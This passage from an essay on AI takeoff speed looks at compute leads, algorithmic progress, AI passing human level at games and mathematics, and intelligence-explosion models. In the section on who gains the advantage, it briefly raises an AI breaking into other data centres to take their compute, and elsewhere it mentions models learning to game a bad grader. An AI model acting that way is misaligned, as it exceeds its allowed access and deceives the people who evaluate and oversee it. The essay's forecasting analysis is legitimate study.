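| Geometric mean | 5.0 | 8 (+59%) | 6.3 (+26%) |
| Ordinary average | 6 | 8 (+33%) | 8.7 (+44%) |

By the last row, relieving the shortage helps less than buying more chips. A large jump therefore needs inputs that are poor substitutes for one another, and it is hard to tell how poor they are in AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the split of AI companies' research spending between people, data and compute as one of the biggest unknowns.

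"Bottleneck" and "overhang" describe two parts of the same situation. In the example, ideas are the bottleneck, and the six unused units of compute and six of data are the overhang. The overhang limits how big a jump can be, but it doesn't cause one. If ideas rise from 2 to 8 in small steps over several years, progress rises in small steps too.

AI has already used up one large overhang, which produced very fast growth but no single jump. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to chips designed for AI. Vast amounts of text already existed in digital form. Since the beginning of 2022, the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold, but this took more than four years,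 at roughly fivefold a year, and many companies shared in it.

### What a tenfold lead in hardware is worth

A lead in compute can be converted into months if we know how fast compute is growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute needs ln 10 / ln 4.1 = 1.63 years, or about 20 months, to reach the compute the leader has today.

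The rival's methods will also improve in the meantime. If better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective every year, the rival's effective compute grows 11.5-fold a year and the delay falls to 11 months. Ho, Denain and colleagues, in the study behind Epoch AI's index, estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, which would cut the delay to under nine months. If a chip shortage limited everyone to doubling their compute each year, the 11-month delay would grow to 16 months.

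Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even enormous leads in compute will eventually count for little. They start from a scaling law for a model trained with *C* operations:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The irreducible part of the loss is 1.7, so extra compute can lower only the rest. Starting from 10²⁰ operations, ten times as much compute lowers the loss from 2.55 to 2.29, but starting from 10²⁶ it lowers the loss only from 1.80 to 1.77.

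They then compare a leader with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both benefit equally from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, but the leader's spending also grows 3.57-fold a year. On these assumptions, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years, to about 0.20, and then narrows. After ten years, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, but the gap has fallen to about 0.09.

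The arithmetic is right, but a shrinking gap in loss needn't mean a shrinking lead. A rival that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays 11 months behind as long as growth continues at the assumed rates, even as the difference in loss approaches zero. The lead in ability depends on how much ability each small improvement in loss brings. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* assumes that each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. On that assumption, a fixed ratio of compute gives a lead of a fixed number of steps, however far along the curve the developers are. With the frontier rising 15 points a year on the Epoch index, a tenfold lead in compute would amount to roughly 11 to 14 points and a twofold lead to three or four. A leader could therefore lose half its compute without falling back much, as ChinaTalk argues, but the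 lead it already has wouldn't disappear either.

The answer depends partly on the choice of measure. Benchmark scores must eventually converge because they cannot exceed 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends this argument to the compute a model uses while answering. It finds that METR's task lengths, which in principle have no upper limit, have also shown sharply diminishing returns to that compute so far.

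Gundlach and colleagues make a good case that cheap models will become very capable, but a much weaker one that the best models will stop mattering. The best model priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens has come much closer to the best model at any price. For models that are cheap to train, however, their rough data point more towards a constant or growing gap. They are also unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, where models can learn skills that human text doesn't contain, or for contests, where a slightly stronger player may win nearly every time. Both exceptions are large, because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what models can do and a struggle between rival developers or countries is a contest.

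### Could a secret method stand in for chips?

A method that cuts the compute needed for a given result tenfold is worth as much as ten times the chips, at least for training. Reasoning models may have come close to that. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold gain in pretraining compute, although the models cost more to run. A rival that relied only on its growing budget would have needed about 20 months to catch up, but Google did it in three and a half months with its own reasoning model.

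Hiring more researchers is unlikely to produce a method like this on demand. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, according to the research that Cunningham and colleagues review, steady progress has required an ever-growing research effort, because each discovery makes the next one harder. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and companies often devote a large share of their compute to experiments. A company that hired ten times as many people and bought no chips would have a long queue for its computers. (AI that can replace researchers runs into the same queue, though it could add to the workforce far faster than hiring can.)

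A new method may also be worth much more to a developer with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of network at a range of small sizes: transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of loss, and only 1/29 to reach a lower level. They estimate a 352-fold saving when they extrapolate to the compute of 2023, about 10²² operations. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from multiplies the saving by another 3.7. Together these account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most other refinements since 2017 each saved less than half the compute, and each saved about the same share at every size they tested.

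If this is right, compute and ideas are complements in Dafoe's sense. A small team could try a method that works best at large scale, see only a modest benefit at its own scale, and drop it. That makes Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a small group with an odd prototype pulls far ahead, less likely, at least for methods of this kind.

This finding is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to published results and found that changes in how steeply loss falls with scale had contributed negligibly. Gundlach and colleagues had the advantage of running direct experiments, but their largest network had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. They also had little guidance on how to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. Their study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

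### Which input has driven recent progress?

The most direct evidence from inside a company is Kaplan's statement in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic has clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter on that post points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the figure covers only most of the models.

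METR reached a compatible conclusion from Anthropic's internal data. It "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the company's recent acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic won't disclose the actual reasons. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said they are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he admits he doesn't know their figures. If he is right, Anthropic is already using a secret method in place of some hardware.

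Outside estimates give algorithms a smaller share. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, algorithms supply 56% of the growth in effective compute when efficiency grows sixfold a year, and 42% when it grows 2.8-fold. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, from 2019, has fallen 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. They attribute the fall to algorithms, but because the measure is in hours, better chips could also account for some of it.

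Algorithmic progress is harder to separate from compute growth than these figures suggest. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best methods help only at scale, some of what looks like algorithmic progress happened because compute budgets grew. Gains from reinforcement learning are also hard to attribute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index, as IT之家 reports from Kaplan's figures. The later gains could have come from better methods, more practice problems, more compute for practice, or all three.

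A company can need enormous amounts of compute to find a method that makes training cheap. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account is good evidence that the size of the final training run is a poor guide to who is ahead, but it doesn't show that a developer could keep up without the chips for experiments. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz, but the company removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

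### Data that rivals don't have

Dafoe mentions that a single large dataset has sometimes caused a sudden improvement on a particular task. Every large developer can collect the text of the public internet, so it can't give one of them much of a lead. But a company with exclusive rights to a hospital group's records or a chip designer's files could build a model that is far better in that field than its competitors' models. The model's general ability probably wouldn't improve as much.

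Records of how people use a model can help its developer improve it at many kinds of task. If customers use the model to write software, for example, the developer can see which suggestions they kept and which they rejected. But the leading developers all have customers, and more records of the same kind bring diminishing returns, as more text does. A lead in users therefore seems more likely to add gradually to an existing advantage than to create one suddenly.

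Practice tasks with automatic grading are probably the most valuable data now. In Patel's *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a 2025 interview, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that reinforcement learning could bring language models to the level of human experts given the right feedback loop, but that people had shown this conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. With automatic grading, a model can practise on as many problems as the developer can generate and pay to run, so the clearest remaining data bottleneck is a reliable grader. A developer that found a way to grade legal strategy or experimental design as cheaply as a proof could use its spare compute to make rapid progress in that field.

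A company would find it hard to keep such a grader to itself. ChinaTalk describes how Chinese companies follow closely behind American ones by training on the same practice environments and specialised datasets at lower cost. A bad grader can also do harm, because the model may learn to get high scores without doing the task well.

### Running thousands of copies

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough hardware to run many copies. Suppose it spent 10²⁶ operations over 100 days on a model with 200 billion parameters. Such a model needs about 400 billion operations to write one token, roughly two for each parameter. In another 100 days the same chips could write 250 trillion tokens, enough for about 580,000 copies working at 50 tokens a second. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, but even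 at a tenth of the efficiency there would be 58,000 copies. If each one could do the work of a skilled person, the developer would gain the equivalent of a very large company's workforce almost as soon as training ended.

AI Impacts replies that this is true of nearly all software and rarely causes a jump. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of machines at once, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Similarly, the developer in the example would already have been running thousands of copies of its previous model.

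The success rates for 50-step tasks show when this reply works. If 58,000 copies each attempt one such task, and the new model completes 53% of them and the old one 28%, output rises from about 16,000 finished tasks to 31,000. Adding copies increases both totals but doesn't change the ratio between them. If the old model completed only 0.5%, output would rise from about 300 to 31,000, a hundredfold. Copying therefore amplifies an existing jump, as AI Impacts accepts, but does not create one.

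In 2018, AI Impacts also accepted that if human-level software had appeared then, it might have spread quickly to a lot of hardware, because it would have been much better than the software already running there. The argument is weaker now that so many chips already run capable models, though it still has some force for work that those models nearly always fail at. A developer can also get a one-time gain by switching its training chips to running models, but it would have to postpone training its next model.

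### When the advantage would go to one developer

An input can put one developer far ahead only if a lack of it is holding progress back and the developer gets much more of it in a short time. Rivals must also be unable to get it, or a substitute, until the leader has benefited. Chips meet the first condition fairly well now that spare capacity has given way to a shortage. But factories deliver them gradually, and Second Thoughts counts five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a frontier model costs. One exception, which Dafoe lists as a possibility, would be an AI that broke into other people's data centres and used their machines. That would suddenly increase its own compute while reducing its rivals'. A new method can also arrive suddenly, but it would have to stay secret to keep rivals from using it too.

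An idea can also give one developer an advantage even when everybody knows it. Suppose progress again equals the smallest input. The leader has 8 units of compute and its rival has 3, but both have 8 of data and 2 of ideas, so both progress at 2. Then someone publishes a method that raises ideas to 8 for everyone. The leader's progress rises to 8, but the rival's rises only to 3 because it is now limited by compute, and it would need more chips to catch up.

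## Does anything change when AI passes human ability?

People have also expected a threshold at human ability. Nothing in the scaling laws refers to people, so a steadily improving model might pass the best human expert without any change of pace. But AI learns largely from what people have written, people judge much of its work, and it competes with them for jobs. Any of these could speed up or slow down progress, or its effects, around human level.

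### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky argues that people occupy a narrow band on the scale of intelligence, with the "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side. Human brains differ far less in design from one another than from the brains of other animals. If crossing this band also takes little engineering effort, AI that took decades to reach the bottom could pass the top very soon afterwards.

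AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that this range is wide. In 1957 William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one round of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. These comparisons leave out everyone who never reached a laboratory or a contest. However, the ratios depend heavily on what is measured. For abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed, the psychologist David Wechsler found in 1935 that the best and worst of a thousand people often differ only two- or threefold.

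Neither kind of evidence reveals much about how hard it is to build a better mind. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so some people's brains will work less well than others' no matter how hard brains are to improve. Similarly, it is easier to make a machine worse by breaking a random part than to make it better by adding one. As AI Impacts points out, a brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a healthy one, and nobody would conclude that an engineer could easily get from one to the other. The time AI has taken to cross the human range is better evidence.

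### How long the crossing took

| Task | AI at beginner level | AI at the top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1952 (already a fair amateur) | 1994 | About 40 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 (a strong professional) | About 20 |
| Labelling pictures | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the longest record, and it shows no sign that the pace of progress changed when programs overtook people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a 1957 program at an Elo rating of about 800, which is a beginner's level. By 2006, Rybka 1.2 had reached 2902, above the highest rating any person had achieved by 2020. That was an average gain of 43 points a year. Between 2006 and 2020 the top computer rating rose to 3558, or 47 points a year. The early ratings are little better than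 guesses, however, and ratings from games between computers aren't strictly comparable with people's.

Chess programs will eventually stop improving, because nobody can play better than perfectly, but that limit is far above the human range. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at a rating of about 3600. The best human player ever, rated 2882, would be expected to score less than 2% against such an opponent. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI in general may well face bottlenecks too, but that there is no reason for them to fall close to human ability.

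Picture labelling fits the narrow-band view better. Programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to beat a trained one. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used modest human standards. The untrained standard was the median of five volunteers' error rates, 19%. The trained standard was the 5.1% error rate of one annotator who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Hardly anyone devotes their life to labelling pictures, as some people do to chess, so the trained standard is probably lower than it could be.

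The evidence from the games in the table has weaknesses too. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early programs. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) notes that the 2018 result looks less impressive if the program is limited to giving commands at human speed.

Newer methods seem to cross the range of human ability faster. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that AI was close to human performance in Atari video games only around 2014 and 2015, and that by early 2016 its average score was about six times the human level. How long AI takes to cross the range depends on the pace of progress as well as the range's width. At ten times the historical pace, chess programs would have gone from beginner to champion in five years, without any sudden jump in ability.

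### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and became superhuman after three days of self-play. A few weeks later, AlphaZero applied much the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

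Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the progress of Go programs as evidence for a fast takeoff. In about two years, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any person, without AI improving its own design. He also thought AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson's view that strong AI would need many specialised parts from many companies, because the program was fairly simple and did without centuries of human knowledge of the game.

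Brundage attributed much of AlphaGo's lead to effort and hardware. AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on Go. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, and a version with one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Those programs were also improving quickly, since their makers had begun to use neural networks too. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, and he was off by only a year.

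Later versions of AlphaGo are harder to fit to the trend. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano put AlphaZero about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After adjusting for extra hardware and for self-play, which exaggerates differences in rating, he settled on about ten years. That would be just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

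Christiano's explanation is that hardly anyone had invested in Go before. Chess is a rough test of this, because many people had worked on it for decades. Princeton CITP puts AlphaZero's chess Elo rating at about 3500, compared with about 3400 for Stockfish, the best conventional program in its comparison. At 50 points of improvement a year, AlphaZero was only two years ahead. This supports his explanation, although chess programs also had less room to improve because they were already close to perfect play.

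Christiano first measured progress in Go in "stones", a unit based on the handicaps that players give each other, and concluded that reaching the level of the best humans was not a big jump. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had found, in hindsight, a unit that made the trend look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He does agree with Yudkowsky that AlphaZero was far ahead of trend, and that AI research would take off extremely fast if it progressed in the same way.

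Human level probably affected progress in Go only indirectly. The chance to beat the world's best players is a good reason to put a large team on a game, so human level may attract money without being a technical threshold. Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had tried the same method 10 or 20 years later, faster computers might have taken it from amateur to superhuman in one leap.

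### Would AI replace people all at once?

Even if ability rises smoothly, its value might jump when AI becomes slightly better than the people it competes with. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, so AI overtakes some of them long before others. Each person also does many tasks, and AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks.

Direct contests don't produce a sharp threshold either. A chess program rated 50 points above the champion, about a year's progress, would score only 57% against him. It would need a lead of 400 points, or about eight years' progress, to score 91%.

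Price also spreads out the change, because a cheap program can win customers before it is as good as a person. But how gradual the change feels depends on how fast AI improves. If AI takes ten years to go from the level of the weakest workers to that of the strongest, people have time to retrain and employers to reorganise. If it takes six months, smooth progress may feel much like a jump. Even if progress is slow, the change within a single task could be abrupt, because a developer can run as many copies of a slightly better program as its chips allow.

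Uneven skills could also cause a jump. To replace a person completely, AI must be good enough at every part of the job, including the part it does worst. By then it is likely to be far better than people at the other parts. For example, when self-driving cars are safe enough to become common, they may already be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would improve suddenly.

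AI Impacts argues that if progress jumps when AI passes human ability, it should also jump whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, but large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine for the parts of a job it does well before it can do the whole job. Drivers already let computers choose the route, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill. If a computer reacts very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its speed.

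Speed is the most important exception. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a job 100 times as fast as a person, who still has to do the other tenth. The job then takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of the original time, so it goes about nine times as fast. If AI suddenly learns to do the last tenth equally fast, the whole job goes 100 times as fast, an elevenfold jump. If the human share shrinks gradually, to 5%, 2% and then 1%, the job goes 17, 34 and then 50 times as fast, and automating the last 1% only doubles the speed. A jump therefore requires AI to learn, all at once, to do a large part of the job that people still had to do.

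### When there are no better examples

There are also reasons to expect progress to slow near human level. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what people wrote, and no text shows how to do something better than anyone has done it. A model may surpass each writer by combining the knowledge of many, but more text of the same quality would improve it less and less.

Feedback from people becomes less reliable too. A grader who can't tell a correct argument from a subtly wrong one will reward whichever looks more convincing. Training would then make the model more persuasive without making it right more often.

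Self-play avoids both problems in games. The program plays both sides, and the rules decide who won. It then adjusts its network to favour the moves that led to wins, which gives it a stronger opponent for the next game. Grace reports that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Reaching that level therefore didn't require human games, which may even have held the earlier program back.

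In mathematics and programming, proofs and automatic tests can serve the same purpose as the rules of a game. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, even if nobody understands the proof. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks current methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. These methods help less where the test is slow or the goal is vague. Nobody can find out by self-play whether a drug is safe over ten years or whether a law is fair.

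### Mathematics in 2026

AI has since gone beyond what people had managed in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new results from a single model, which had tried about 4,000 problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations unless P = NP. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model used an average of three hours' worth of compute per solution, mostly with one standard prompt. By one ranking, it solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

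On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that separate programs then checked the proof itself. These checks took a day, although the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. By contrast, OpenAI has withdrawn three of its October manuscripts, all from a group that had no Lean proofs.

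These results came much sooner than people expected. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Only six months had passed since a language model first solved a fairly well-known open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. This is strong evidence that AI progress doesn't have to slow down when it reaches the top of human ability, if a computer can check the AI's work.

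The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence of a jump. A famous problem is either solved or unsolved, so steady improvement in a model can look sudden, as it did when models broke into AISI's hardest network. OpenAI had also proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, though the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called the full proof a "very big leap forward" from that result (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026). People also still contributed to the proof. Alpöge chose the line of attack, and Claude outpaced him only later.

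### Two in five freelance projects

AI is much less dominant in ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

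The odds of success therefore rose 27-fold in about a year, from 1 success for every 39 failures to about 7 for every 10. That is very fast, but the best agent still fell short of a professional on most projects in the same month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. One likely reason is that a client's requirements are harder to turn into an automatic test than a theorem is. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill needed for such proofs doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

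It is hard to find a single moment in this record when AI reached human level. Programs passed the best people at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017. In mathematics, AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations, yet most of the 500 problems in that ranking remain open. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises placing people and AI on a single scale of intelligence. Even on a composite index, the date when AI passes human level depends heavily on which tasks the index includes.

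Anyone who waits for AI to match people at everything before preparing for its effects will therefore wait too long, because AI will by then be far better than people at many things. The last few gaps could still matter a great deal if they hold up a whole job, as in the example where people still have to do a tenth of the work. Closing them could have the largest effect in AI research, because faster research would also speed up the progress that follows.

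## Could AI that does AI research turn steady progress into a runaway?

Closing the last gaps in AI's abilities could matter most in AI research, because a better AI could then help build an even better one. This software feedback loop requires better programs and training methods, but no extra chips. If each round of improvement takes less time than the last, the loop becomes an intelligence explosion.

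I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. His argument leaves out how hard each improvement is. The design after that might take ten times as much work. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* accounts for this difficulty by treating the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as the effort spent on improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. While people do the work, effort grows about as fast as companies can hire. Once the system does the work itself, effort grows with its intelligence. If resistance then stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. The doublings come faster if resistance falls and slower if it rises.

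Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as a question of how much thinking ability a mind gains by investing the ability it already has in improving itself. He looked for evidence in human evolution. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for a very long time even though large brains use a lot of energy, which suggests that the extra tissue did not bring sharply diminishing benefits. This is weak evidence about software, because evolution selected for survival, not research ability. Economists have since tried to measure the returns to research directly.

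### When doublings get shorter

The standard model is an equation for the quality of AI software, *A*. When *A* doubles, the same ability takes half as much compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a version of this equation for technology in general:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

*L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as researchers use up the easy ideas.

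If AI supplies the labour, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A* and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
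|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | Under 2 months | 4.7 years |
| 0 | 100% | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 123% | 6.5 years | 30 years |

In the top row, the doublings take no more than 5.3 years in total, however many there are. Taken literally, this means *A* would reach infinity on a particular date. In practice, the explosion has to end before then, as software approaches the best that the hardware allows.

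Researchers often combine the two exponents into a single figure for the returns to research, *r* = λ/β. This is how many times software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research labour. The loop accelerates if *r* is above 1, but *r* doesn't determine how quickly. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32, *r* is 1.25 and each doubling takes 95% as long as the last. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, *r* is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 87% as long.

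### Are the returns above 1?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers have recorded its progress in detail. They put its returns at 0.825, which is too low for a runaway. For the other fields they gave 90% ranges:

| Field | Returns to research, *r* |
|---|---|
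| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little practice a program needs) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for large logic puzzles) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1. Erdil and his co-authors warn that the obvious way to estimate *r*, dividing the growth rate of software quality by that of research effort, probably overestimates the returns substantially for chess. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, interprets their results as returns of about 1.25 for software overall, and uses the exponents 0.4 and 0.32. With those figures, the loop would accelerate only gently.

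Researchers at Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, think a fast explosion is more likely than not. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson first argued that the returns could be high enough for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then modelled what would follow once AI could do all AI research. Their result depends on the initial speed-up in research, on *r*, and on how far software is from its limits. They estimated a 60% chance that the explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

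These figures don't provide much independent support for a high *r*, because Davidson and Houlden rely heavily on estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. Those estimates mostly cover small, specialised programs, and the researchers were all human. Forecasters in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) were more cautious. They gave about a one in five chance that progress would become three times as fast if AI outperformed people at month-long research projects.

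### What if people still do some of the research?

The basic loop assumes that AI does all the work. Suppose instead that a share *f* of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 1 − *f* of its original time, so research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, while automating 90% makes research 10 times as fast and 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the speed by as much as the first 90% did.

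Steady automation could produce a steep acceleration late in the process. If the automated share of research rises from 50% by ten percentage points a year, research runs at 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 times its original speed. A year later the share reaches 100%, and only constraints outside this calculation, such as the supply of chips, limit the speed.

More AI researchers can't make up for a task that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two benefits of better technology: it lets the same chips supply more AI labour, and it shrinks the share of tasks that people must do. Suppose people must do 20% of the work, so research can speed up at most fivefold. Running ten times as many AI researchers brings the speed-up closer to that cap but doesn't raise it. But if doubling the level of technology cuts the human share to 14%, the cap rises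 to about sevenfold. An explosion therefore depends on models learning new kinds of research as well as needing fewer chips to run.

The AI workforce also needs chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these chips from those used for experiments and those used to train the final model. A shortage of any of the three could weaken the loop.

### Do experiments need more chips?

Chips for experiments are the most disputed of these bottlenecks. Even if AI systems had a thousand times as many ideas as human researchers, they would still have to wait, as humans do, for chips to test them.

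*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models research effort as *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3, where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical work and equipment. The 0.7 is the share of American research spending that pays for labour. For an AI company, *P* can stand for the experiments it can run. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.7, the values that earlier made each doubling 19% shorter than the last. If AI multiplies the thinking but the number of experiments stays fixed, the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(0.7−0.7), which is constant, so the acceleration disappears. If better software also makes experiments cheaper in the same proportion, *P* grows with *A* and the acceleration returns.

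Defenders of the feedback loop argument point out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past, because a method that halves the compute for training also halves it for test runs. This works well if researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones. But some methods may show their value only at the scale of the best models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. If a company uses better algorithms to train a stronger model on all its chips, testing the next idea at full scale still takes all its chips.

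In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on AI companies' research compute and wages to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far companies switch from researchers to chips when researchers become relatively more expensive. A value above 1 means that labour and chips can readily replace each other. At 0.5, if the two inputs carry equal weight, even unlimited labour only doubles research output with a fixed supply of chips. At zero, extra labour without extra chips adds nothing.

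Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave a σ well above 1, which implies that a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ fell to about zero. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need experiments of a fixed size or experiments that grow with the best models. The data were also limited, and Whitfill and Wu hope to get better estimates from randomised trials.

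AI might also get more out of the same number of experiments by choosing them better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt at each task among 24 recruited human experts, Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

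A company whose researchers became 2.3 times as efficient in this way would in effect have 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. That makes the bottleneck less severe than it looked in 2025. But this efficiency can't keep doubling for long, since even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments. Eight tasks also don't show whether good judgment carries over to the largest training runs.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

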